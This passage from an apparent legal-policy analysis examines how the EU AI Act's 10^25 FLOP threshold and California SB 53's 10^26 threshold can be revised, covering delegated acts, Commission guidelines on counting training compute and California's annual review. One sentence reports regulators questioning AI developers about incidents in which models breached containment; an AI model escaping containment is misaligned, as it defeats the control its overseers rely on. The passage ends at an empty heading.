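The Commission would take less legal risk by adding activities to the compute count than by removing ones the recital names. A delegated act that named rollouts would make the recital's general wording more specific, since it already covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Removing synthetic data, however, would contradict an example the recital gives. Recitals do not bind in the way articles do, but judges use them to interpret unclear words such as "cumulative". It would therefore be risky to use a delegated act to adopt the proposal by Erben and colleagues to leave reusable synthetic data out of the total, whatever its technical merits.

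Article 53(5) offers a less direct route. The best argument for it is that the two provisions both concern a model's training compute. A provider that must record its compute by a prescribed method would find it hard to give the Commission a different figure in a notification under Article 52. For the model discussed earlier, one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.1 × 10^25. If the Commission made the second method binding for documentation, the provider's own records would contain a figure above the threshold.

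The provider would still have a respectable legal argument. Annex XI covers "the computational resources used to train the model", without the word "cumulative", and Article 53(5) exists to help providers fill in that annex. EU courts can annul a measure if an institution used its power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. The provider could raise that objection against a methodology that settled which activities count as training in order to move models across the threshold, but not against one that only standardised the arithmetic.

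On balance, the narrower reading of both powers seems better. The Commission can change the compute threshold under Article 51(3) and the calculation methods for documentation under Article 53(5). When it sets a new threshold, it can probably also state how it interprets the compute count, provided that it stays within recital 111. Redefining the count separately from a new threshold would be open to challenge, especially because the EU treaties allow delegated acts to affect only non-essential elements of a law.

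The Commission could avoid the dispute by adjusting the threshold to compensate. If it thought providers were typically leaving out a fifth of their compute, it could set the threshold at 8 × 10^24, which would catch a provider whose full total was 10^25. This is crude, since it would also catch providers who count everything and reach a total of 9 × 10^24. So far the Commission has put its interpretation of what counts into guidelines, which need no delegated power.

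### A duty without a deadline

The wording "shall adopt ... when necessary" in Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to act but leaves it to judge when action is necessary. The Commission's own explanations have been inconsistent. The questions and answers mentioned above use "may", while its *General FAQ* states that the Commission "must" adjust the threshold when necessary. In another list of answers, dated October 2025, the European Commission (2025) includes the threshold among the parts of the Act that it can amend without going back to the legislature.

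Article 51(3) binds the Commission more tightly than some provisions of the Act and less tightly than others. Articles 52(4), 53(5) and 53(6) only empower the Commission, so it may choose never to use those powers. Article 2(13), added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on certain high-risk AI systems by 2 August 2027. The word "shall" in Article 51(3) means that the Commission cannot accept that the threshold is out of date and then decline to act for convenience. But the article does not require it to examine the question by a given date or publish its answer.

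That makes the duty hard to enforce. EU law allows an action against an institution for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, when the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully missed a legal deadline for adopting delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Someone suing over Article 51(3) would instead have to show first that an update was necessary, and courts give the Commission considerable discretion on technical judgements. A private party can normally complain only about the absence of an act that concerns it directly, so a member state, the Council or the Parliament would be better placed to sue than a company.

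The evidence in such a case would only partly favour an update. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a study for the Commission's own research centre. The Commission could answer that algorithms have improved too, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is more capable than one trained with that much compute in 2023. It could add that a provider can already argue under Article 52(2) that its model is an exception. Both points have some force, though they do not fit easily with the Act's definition of the category, which is based on the most advanced models. A court would probably accept either as a reason to wait.

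### The procedure in Article 97

All four powers follow the procedure set out on the European Commission's *Article 97* page. Article 53(6) refers only to Article 97(2), which covers how long the power lasts, but Article 97(6) expressly applies the objection procedure to Article 53(6) as well. The Commission must first consult experts designated by each member state, though it doesn't have to follow their advice. Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, the Parliament and the Council receive all the documents at the same time as those experts, and their own specialists may attend the meetings. The Commission should hear of any serious opposition at this stage.

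Under recital 111, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, should consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts on changes to the threshold. Article 97 does not require a public consultation, but the Commission usually publishes draft delegated acts on its website for four weeks of comments. It can skip this step in urgent cases.

The Commission then adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council simultaneously. The act enters into force only if neither institution objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. It can enter into force sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

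Under the treaties, the Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, whether or not they vote, and the Council only by a qualified majority. These majorities are hard to reach, so a moderately unpopular act is likely to survive. Neither institution can amend the text. If the Commission chose 10^26 and the Parliament preferred 5 × 10^25, the Parliament could only block the act, leaving the threshold at 10^25, and hope that the Commission came back with a number closer to 5 × 10^25.

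The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's delegated power at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date specified in the decision. It does not affect acts already in force, but that protection would not cover an act still in its objection period.

### How long a change to 10^26 would take

Suppose the Commission decides on Monday 11 January 2027 to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The dates below use the periods set in Article 97. The article sets no minimum or maximum time for preparation, so the preparation time is an assumption.

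| Step | Fastest case | Middle case | Slowest case without an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission decides to act | 11 January 2027, with a draft already written | 11 January 2027 | 11 January 2027 |
| Public comments on the draft | 11 January to 8 February 2027 | 3 to 31 May 2027 | 4 October to 1 November 2027 |
| Adoption and notification | 1 March 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 10 January 2028 |
| End of the objection period | 12 April 2027, after both institutions clear the act early | 1 October 2027, after three months | 10 July 2028, after six months |
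| Entry into force | 20 April 2027 | 28 October 2027 | 6 August 2028 |

The last row includes a week for publication. The act then takes effect the next day in the fastest case and after the usual 20 days in the others. The change takes a little over three months in the fastest case, nine and a half in the middle case and almost nineteen in the slowest.

The fastest case is possible but optimistic, because member-state experts would have to meet within weeks, the Commission would have to make few changes after the comments, and both the Parliament and the Council would have to finish their scrutiny early. The Parliament and the Council have little reason to hurry unless providers face an imminent deadline. Governments that want a higher threshold might encourage the Council to clear the act early, but members of the Parliament who think that 10^26 would exempt too many models could let the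 three-month scrutiny period run out or ask for three more months.

The process has no fixed maximum length. If the Parliament objected on 10 July 2028, the Commission would have to drop the change or start again with a new act and a new objection period. The Commission could also take more than a year to prepare the first act. Even without an objection, nineteen months is long enough for the largest training runs to grow roughly tenfold at the pace that Erben and colleagues measured. A threshold of 10^26 that suited the largest runs in January 2027 would by then be about ten times too low, as 10^25 was at the start.

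Most of the variation in timing comes from preparation and politics. Article 97 accounts for a few weeks to six months. The Commission could shorten the rest by keeping a draft ready and by consulting experts on a method for setting the threshold, so that each later update needed only new data. A delegated act that lowered the threshold would follow the same procedure, but the Commission would have to choose the starting date more carefully, because a provider has only two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition.

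Legislation is sometimes nearly as fast. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later. This was unusually quick because the legislature was trying to postpone obligations that would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, and few bills face that kind of pressure. Still, it shows that part of the delegated procedure's advantage is its narrow scope, which lets the Commission change one number without opening the rest of the AI Act to negotiation.

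### The five-year grant and the 2026 amendment

The Commission holds the four powers for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on how it has used them by the end of October 2028, nine months before the period ends. The powers then renew automatically, without a vote, for another five years, until the end of July 2034, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The deadline for objecting is three months before the first period ends, or about the end of April 2029. If either objected, the threshold would stay at the number then in force, and only new legislation could change it.

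The report is the only fixed occasion on which Article 97 requires the Commission to account for its use of the powers. It is a weak check on an outdated threshold because it comes more than four years after the Act entered into force and covers all the delegated powers together. The Commission could also meet the requirement by reporting that it had not used Article 51(3).

EU Regulation 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, replaced three paragraphs of Article 97 but changed little that matters here. It added two delegated powers unrelated to training compute, with their own five-year period from 27 July 2026. The four older powers keep their original starting date, so their period did not restart. The objection period, the possibility of early clearance and the rules on revocation remain.

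The threshold is also unchanged. The regulation's amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so Articles 51, 52 and 53 keep their earlier wording, including the figure of 10^25. The legislature removed several of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts (measures that set uniform conditions for applying a law) because it judged them not strictly necessary, but it kept the delegated powers over general-purpose models.

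The Omnibus proposal left out the 10^25 threshold because the Commission could revise it independently and preferred to handle it separately from its wider simplification of digital law. The omission does not mean the Commission had decided that 10^25 was still the right number. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to brief member states' representatives on an update at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. CCIA, a technology lobby group whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon, complained to Euronews that the proposal had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

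In the same report, Bertuzzi writes that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported both a revised threshold and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. Article 52(2) already lets providers rebut it by showing that their model is exceptional. If the experts wanted a broader or quicker mechanism, a delegated act could not easily create it, because none of the four powers covers the procedure in Article 52(2).

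In April 2026 Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to the separate update, although experts and EU governments had urged it to act. One reason may be that a new threshold would not have fixed the weaknesses of the compute test itself. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'*, had already reported in February 2025 that reinforcement learning and efficiency gains were undermining the test, and that the search for other criteria had begun. Officials who expect to replace the test have less reason to spend months adjusting its threshold. Meanwhile, providers have to apply the old threshold, and since August 2026 they have faced fines for applying it incorrectly.

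There is no public sign that the Commission had drafted, consulted on or adopted a delegated act under any of the four powers by early December 2026. The evidence is strongest up to 27 July, the date of the consolidated text that still contains the 10^25 threshold. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones between February 2025 and August 2028, none of which is a change to the threshold. A draft sent only to the member states' experts might not yet be public. But an act changing the threshold would still have to pass through the Parliament and the Council, so providers planning training runs for early 2027 have good reason to assume that 10^25 will apply.

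## Commission guidelines as a faster, non-binding way to change the count

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and providers needed to know by then how to count training compute. The AI Act itself addresses this in only one sentence of a recital, so the Commission added detail in guidelines, which Article 96 requires it to write on the Act's practical implementation. It opened a consultation on 22 April 2025, closed it a month later, presented a draft to the member states on 30 June and published the guidelines on 18 July, 87 days after the consultation opened. Unlike a delegated act, the guidelines had no objection period, and a revision would not have one either.

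In its annex on training compute, the European Commission explains that training methods are too varied, and change too fast, for a precise and exhaustive list. It therefore sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It also gives examples of compute to count and to exclude, and warns that the exclusions may change as technology evolves.

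### What the guidelines count

Some of the examples settle points that recital 111 leaves open. A provider that merges existing models, or starts from another model's weights, must add the compute used to produce those weights. A provider that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Providers do not count compute used for model evaluations or for research projects that contributed only to staff knowledge.

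The guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer that spends 8 × 10^23 FLOP generating a dataset can therefore remove that amount from its total by publishing it. Few companies would give rivals their data for this reason alone, but one whose total is just above 10^25 FLOP might. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with recital 111, which does not distinguish public synthetic data from private.

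The guidelines do not mention rollouts or reinforcement learning, but rollouts very probably count because they fit the description of private synthetic data. If so, the 100-sample example implies that failed attempts within a successful run count too. The treatment of an abandoned reinforcement learning run is less clear, but it probably does not count, because the Commission excludes failed experiments in synthetic data generation if the developer discards the results.

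The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. Suppose a company releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then improves it with three rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The third round brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, and the company has to notify the Commission. The company could object that recital 111 covers only activities "prior to deployment", and that the first release was the deployment.

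### From the working paper to the final text

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) was the working paper for the spring consultation. Several of its numbers and methods had changed by July.

| Point | Working paper, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that indicates a general-purpose model | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
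| What a provider estimates before pre-training | Pre-training compute | All training compute |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts reinforcement learning from human feedback by name | Not named; the general rule applies |
| Required accuracy | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% are presumed valid | Overall error within 30% of the estimate |
| Parameters in the formula 6 × P × D | Those active for each token | All of them, and only for some dense models |
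| When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk | Above a third of the original model's training compute |

The first row concerns who the general-purpose rules cover, a much larger group than the providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform and gives no compute figure. The closest it comes is recital 98, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data. To convert that into FLOP, the AI Office looked at four models of roughly this size, trained with between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission used eight models for the final text, trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had decided that several of the earlier examples were unrepresentative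 because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The criterion rose tenfold because the Commission picked different models for comparison. A text model trained with 3 × 10^22 FLOP would have been presumed to be a general-purpose model under the working paper, but it fell below the final criterion. The Commission thus decided whom the law should reach without a vote in the Parliament or the Council. The working paper was only a proposal, so no provider had organised its compliance around 10^22. Changing a figure that companies already use would probably meet more resistance.

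The second row matters more for reinforcement learning. In its April working paper, the AI Office reasoned that pre-training was still the "vast majority" of training compute, so a provider needed to estimate only that part before starting. In the final July text, the Office dropped this statement and asked for an estimate of the total in advance. The developer in the earlier worked example plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 1.6 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. Under the working paper, it could have started pre-training without notifying anyone, as long as it kept monitoring its compute. Under the final text, its estimate before starting is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and it has two weeks to notify.

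Other changes made the count looser. With a 30% margin, a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. The margin is realistic, given how far apart the two standard methods of estimation can be, and the provider must still use its best judgement and document its assumptions. But the error from leaving out all the reinforcement learning in the worked example would fit within that margin. The new wording of the formula also removes the ready-made shortcut that the working paper had offered providers of mixture-of-experts models.

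### The one-third rule

The Act recognises that a modified model can be a new model, but it does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for the modification's compute at a third of what was used to train the original. A Commission spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that many European businesses only modify existing models and should not carry all the obligations for a small change.

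Suppose a company takes a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 5 × 10^24 for further reinforcement learning. Under the working paper, it would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk, because it used more than a third of 10^25. Under the final rule, it does not become a provider, because it used less than a third of the original model's compute, or 2 × 10^25. But if the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold in the guidelines falls to a third of 10^25, and the company becomes a provider. This gives the company a strong reason to produce a defensible estimate.

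The new rule also opened a small gap. The working paper had a separate test for models that began below 10^25 FLOP and passed it through modification, because otherwise nobody would have assessed their systemic risks. The final text omits this test. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the company that modified the model normally has no provider's duties. The gap affects only originals above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, since a smaller model cannot reach 10^25 by growing less than a third.

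Rollouts complicate the rule because the guidelines use two definitions of training compute. They use the cumulative total to decide whether a model has systemic risk. For other models, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which on the natural reading excludes generating rollouts. Suppose a company modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, using 10^24 FLOP for rollouts and 6 × 10^23 for updates. The modification used more than half as much compute as the original training by the cumulative definition, but only a fifth as much by the narrower one. The European Commission expects few modifications to pass the threshold now, and more as companies use more compute for them. How soon that happens will depend partly on which definition the Commission applies.

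### What non-binding means in practice

The Commission cannot use guidelines to replace 10^25 with another number, but it can soften the threshold somewhat. When a provider argues that its model is an exception, the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 and whether the model is among the most advanced. Accepting most such arguments from providers slightly above the threshold could give them much of the relief that a higher threshold would. They would still have to prove their case and meet all the duties until the Commission accepted it.

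Guidelines also limit the authority that issues them. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case about the Commission's guidelines on fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published rules in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. But the Court also let the Commission apply new, stricter guidelines to earlier conduct, because companies should have foreseen that its policy might change. A provider can therefore expect the Commission to follow its current guidelines, but the Commission may still change them.

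Suppose a provider spends 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another 8 × 10^23 on a synthetic dataset, which it publishes. The total is 1.03 × 10^25. The provider relies on the exemption for public data and counts only 9.5 × 10^24, so it does not notify the Commission. It releases the model in March 2027.

In January 2028 the Commission deletes the exemption. The guidelines set no notice period for amendments, so the provider may have only two weeks to notify the Commission, and it must begin evaluations, incident reporting and security work for a model that customers already use. The provider is unlikely to be fined for the previous ten months, because Article 101 of the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, and it would be hard to show that following the Commission's published method was negligent.

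Suppose the Commission keeps the exemption and the Court of Justice rejects it. A provider cannot normally ask the EU courts to annul guidelines, because they are not binding, but a national court could refer the question to the Court of Justice while hearing a dispute between the provider and a business customer. The Court might well rule that recital 111 covers all synthetic data generation. Its interpretations normally apply from the date a provision took effect, so the model would have belonged in the systemic-risk category from the start. The Commission would have to drop the exemption. The provider would still have a strong defence against a fine, but a weaker one against the customer, who never agreed to the Commission's reading and may have a contract in which the provider promised to comply with the Act.

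The guidelines could also err by counting too much compute. If the Court held that discarded samples do not count, a provider that had notified the Commission only because it included them would have paid for evaluations and security measures that the law did not require, with little prospect of getting the money back. For a large company, that is usually a smaller loss than a dispute with the regulator, so providers near the threshold have reason to include compute when they are unsure whether it counts.

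### Revision and enforcement in 2026

There is no clear evidence that the Commission revised the counting rules in 2026 or consulted on a revision. In May 2026 the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update of 30 July, gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, which conflict with each other and with the Commission's page. It still puts the criterion for a general-purpose model at 10^23. A later revision is possible.

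The AI Office has also answered frequently asked questions about the rules for general-purpose AI models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. These answers are even easier to change than guidelines. The Act's scientific panel could also press for a revision, but counting compute was not among the subjects of its November meeting. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists those subjects as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons-related risks and loss of control.

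The legal status of the guidelines did not change when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. They already had some effect before then, because the Commission could designate models and rule on claimed exceptions from August 2025. In that first year, however, it could not use its new powers to demand information from a provider, and it could not fine one for a wrong count. Now it can ask for the assumptions behind an estimate and compare them with the guidelines, so providers take a much greater risk if they depart from the guidelines without explaining why.

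Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. The Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. No dispute over a provider's compute total has become public, so neither the Commission nor a court has had to decide openly whether a discarded rollout counts.

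## California's annual review and the legislature's final say

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology, which mainly approves and oversees the state government's own IT projects, to review three of SB 53's definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature. The Legislature can adopt a recommendation, change it or ignore it. California has no counterpart to the Commission's delegated acts, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations until a new statute takes effect.

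### What the department reviews

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the text, which states what each definition should cover. "Frontier model" should cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, and "frontier developer" should cover companies that develop such models and are themselves at the frontier. "Large frontier developer" should cover well-resourced frontier developers, which the law currently identifies by annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must assess recent evidence and recommend "whether and how" to update the definitions.

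The definition of a frontier model contains the compute threshold and the list of activities that count towards it, so the department's recommendations could cover every part of the counting rule. The department could propose counting discarded rollouts, prescribing a method of estimation or replacing compute with another test. According to *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis of 11 September 2025, recommendations may include criteria based on what a model can do. This remit is wider than the Commission's delegated powers, which probably do not extend to redefining the count.

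The targets leave some doubt about which way the threshold should move. The committee's analysis mentions more efficient training, which is an argument for lowering it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar point, estimating that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, training that took 10^26 operations in June 2026 would take about 4.4 × 10^25 in January 2028 to reach the same level of ability, so a threshold tied to that level would have to fall by more than half.

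The statute is meant to cover frontier models, which favours raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. The department would have trouble justifying lowering it solely because training has become more efficient, but the Legislature can choose a different aim.

### The five considerations and where they conflict

The department must consider comparable thresholds elsewhere, stakeholder input, how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

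Comparable thresholds are those in international standards, or in federal law, guidance or regulations, for managing catastrophic risk. The EU's 10^25 threshold is in a foreign law, which is not strictly an international standard, but the department can reasonably look at it because the committee's analysis describes this consideration as covering other jurisdictions. The department must consider comparable thresholds but need not adopt them. Once the federal government adopts a definition in a law or regulation, however, the department "shall align" with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Federal guidance and bills pending in Congress do not trigger this duty.

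If Congress enacted a threshold of 10^27, for example, the department would have to recommend 10^27 unless it found that the figure left out models at the frontier. A federal definition based on capability tests would be harder to align with, because the department must also aim for definitions that developers can apply before training begins. The duty to align applies only to the department's report, so the Legislature could keep 10^26 in either case.

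The stakeholders include academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The section does not give priority to any of them.

The other three considerations resemble criteria from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. In its draft, the group judged possible thresholds by how early one can determine the result, how easily one can measure it and whether outsiders can verify it, according to *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025). Compute does fairly well on all three, which is a large part of its appeal to lawmakers.

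Training compute becomes harder to estimate early and to verify once the department tries to make the count more complete. When pre-training starts, a developer may not know how many rollouts it will need for reinforcement learning. A cloud company could confirm that the chips were busy but might not be able to tell whether they were generating rollouts or answering customers' questions. A rule confined to pre-training would be easier to apply early and to check, but it would leave out a growing share of the compute.

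Nobody can run a capability test before the model exists. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as an initial filter and capability evaluations as a complement. A developer would then know early that its model might be covered, but would have to wait for the evaluations to be sure.

The revenue test for large frontier developers involves a similar trade-off. A company knows its revenue for the previous year, and publicly traded companies disclose theirs. But a start-up can raise and spend billions of dollars on training before its annual revenue reaches $500 million, so the test can miss a developer with ample resources. Spending on AI research measures those resources better, but outsiders can rarely see it, and the company has to decide which projects count.

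The section does not rank the five considerations. Early determination and simplicity are aims to pursue "if possible", and verifiability is also only an aim. The department could therefore defend either adopting a more accurate count or keeping the present rule because it is simple.

### Why the department cannot change the definitions itself

The department can only recommend changes to the definition, and some commentary overstates its power. In a Lawfare article, *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) writes that the department "can update this definition". The National Law Review correctly describes a power to recommend, but infers that the law's scope "will likely evolve over time", which will happen only if the Legislature acts. Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it implements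 SB 53. The Legislature must make that choice, though officials can make many of the others.

Under the statute, the department can only recommend changes to the definitions. It "shall make recommendations" and "shall submit a report to the Legislature". Elsewhere in the same law, the Legislature let the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations designating federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions, but it gave the department no similar power over the definitions. The committee's analysis calls the department's role "advisory authority". The Reason Foundation's article describes the role the same way and leaves open whether the department can persuade the Legislature.

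If the report due in January 2027 recommends a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations, a developer that has used 7 × 10^25 will have no new duties when the report appears, but it will have warning that lawmakers may soon consider a bill.

California also has no obvious equivalent of the Commission's guidelines. The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, could publish an interpretation of its unclear phrases, and Curl urges state officials to resolve ambiguities instead of leaving them to lawsuits. But California's administrative law generally prevents state agencies from enforcing a generally applicable interpretation that they have not adopted as a regulation, so informal guidelines on counting compute, like the Commission's, would be open to challenge. An interpretation also could not change the 10^26 threshold.

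### How the power to change the threshold disappeared

California lawmakers drafted two bills that gave state officials the power to update compute thresholds. They passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model and another of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, along with minimum costs for each. It required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating both thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would apply until it acted.

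The agency could not change the cost floors or what counted as training. It had to consider how much compute had gone into models reasonably likely to cause critical harm, as well as federal thresholds and stakeholder input. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation before it took effect. The Governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other four.

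SB 1047's regulations also had a different aim, which was to keep the definition focused on models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, whether or not they were at the frontier. If smaller models became dangerous, the agency would have had good reason to lower the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo mistakenly wrote in April 2025 that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment. That adjustment applied to the dollar amounts, and the agency was to update the compute figures.

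Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it did not account for how and where companies used the models. He did not object to the agency's power over the threshold, and he called adaptability "critical" and wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. In June 2025 the working group's final report recommended mechanisms for updating specific values and for changing the metrics altogether.

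SB 53 initially included such a mechanism. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53* (July 2025), describes a version that applied to any "large developer", defined as one that had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine the term by regulation, and 10^26 would remain the fallback until then. This power was broader than the one in SB 1047 because it covered the whole definition and could have replaced compute with another test.

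The July text also barred the Attorney General from adding developers that were less well resourced, or significantly behind the frontier, unless the Legislature passed a new law. If such developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal. The text listed almost the same five considerations that now guide the Department of Technology, but it did not include the duty to align with a federal definition.

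| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 text | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible official | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Attorney General | Department of Technology |
| Power | Set two compute thresholds by regulation | Redefine "large developer" by regulation | Recommend changes to three definitions |
| Target | Models with a significant risk of critical harm | Well-resourced developers at the frontier | Frontier models, their developers and the well-resourced among them |
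| First deadline | Regulations by 1 January 2027 | Regulations by 1 January 2027 | Report by 1 January 2027 |
| Result if nobody acts | 10^26 for training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | 10^26 | 10^26 |

Inaction would have left the original figures in place under all three texts, but the remedies differ. Under SB 1047, a court could have ordered the agency to issue overdue regulations. A court could also order the Department of Technology to deliver a late report, but it cannot order the Legislature to pass a bill.

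Amendments of 5 September 2025 replaced the Attorney General's power with the department's annual report. Six days later, the committee's analysis gave one general reason for this and more than a dozen other changes, which was to address opposition concerns. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

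The analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended, although some groups may not have had time to update their positions. The analysis does not identify who objected to the Attorney General's power, or why. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's overall weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Lawmakers probably removed the power as a concession to industry, but the record does not show which argument persuaded them.

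Arnold and Bernardo had described the usual objections to letting an agency update a law's definitions five months earlier, in comments to the working group. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch a law beyond its purpose, and an agency may lack the expertise to set a good definition. To address these concerns, Arnold and Bernardo proposed regular reviews, listed criteria, a statement of purpose that limits future changes, and a competent agency with enough staff and data. SB 53 includes the first three, but its drafters removed the agency's power to update the definitions.

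### The first review

The California Department of Technology collected input through an online form, with fields for the three definitions and for optional further comments. It said it would review only input received through the form before 1 June 2026. It also planned information sessions to explain how to submit input, not to debate the definitions.

The department's privacy notice allows it to publish every response with the submitter's name, so the form tells people not to include confidential or proprietary information. This is normal for a public consultation, but it excludes some of the most useful evidence, such as how developers divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The department can look for evidence elsewhere, since the statute requires it to assess recent developments as well as stakeholders' views.

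There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the department had published the responses or its report, which was not yet late. California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August.

### Curl's proposals as possible recommendations

Curl's article illustrates what the department might recommend. One problem it raises is open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Suppose Airbnb takes a version of Qwen, a family of such models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tunes it for customer service. If the original training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and Airbnb adds 10^22, the modified model is above the threshold even though Airbnb contributed less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Airbnb and the state may both be unable to work this out, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much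 compute it used to train Qwen.

Curl thinks the statute seems to require counting cumulative compute, which might technically make Airbnb a frontier developer. But the definition of a frontier developer may cover only a company's own compute, and Airbnb's is far below the threshold. Under that reading, application developers such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build on open-weight models and offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight.

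As a compromise, Curl proposes counting a model's cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. It fits the law's aim of regulating developers who are themselves at the frontier. But it makes the rule more complicated and harder to verify, because someone has to decide what counts as substantial. Cursor, which trains its own models, would probably qualify. A law firm's software supplier that fine-tunes a model once a year is much harder to classify. Curl accepts that this approach is also ambiguous.

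A numerical test for modifications would be easier to apply. Under SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, Airbnb's modification would have been 3,000 times too small to make it the developer of a new covered model. The department could recommend reviving that test, but it would need to fix the rule that the threshold applied only when the original model was covered. If a company started from a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and added 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the test would not apply, even though the total would reach 1.2 × 10^26. A revised test could apply to any modification of at least 3 × 10^25 operations that leaves the model's cumulative total above 10^26.

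Curl also suggests that the department may need to count the teacher model's compute when it considers whether a distilled student model is a frontier model. He concedes that this compute would be difficult to trace, and counting it as a general rule would also bring in very weak students.

Arnold and Bernardo suggest that how a rule treats distilled models should depend on the duty it imposes. Where a rule mainly produces paperwork, a developer with several similar models could comply for only one. Rules meant to prevent or control particular uses may need to cover distilled models too. For SB 53, this might mean one transparency report for a teacher model and the student models that the same company distils from it, but incident reporting for each. The Legislature could enact such a distinction, but it fits poorly within the department's mandate, which covers recommendations on three definitions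 and not on the duties attached to them.

### The earliest date for a change

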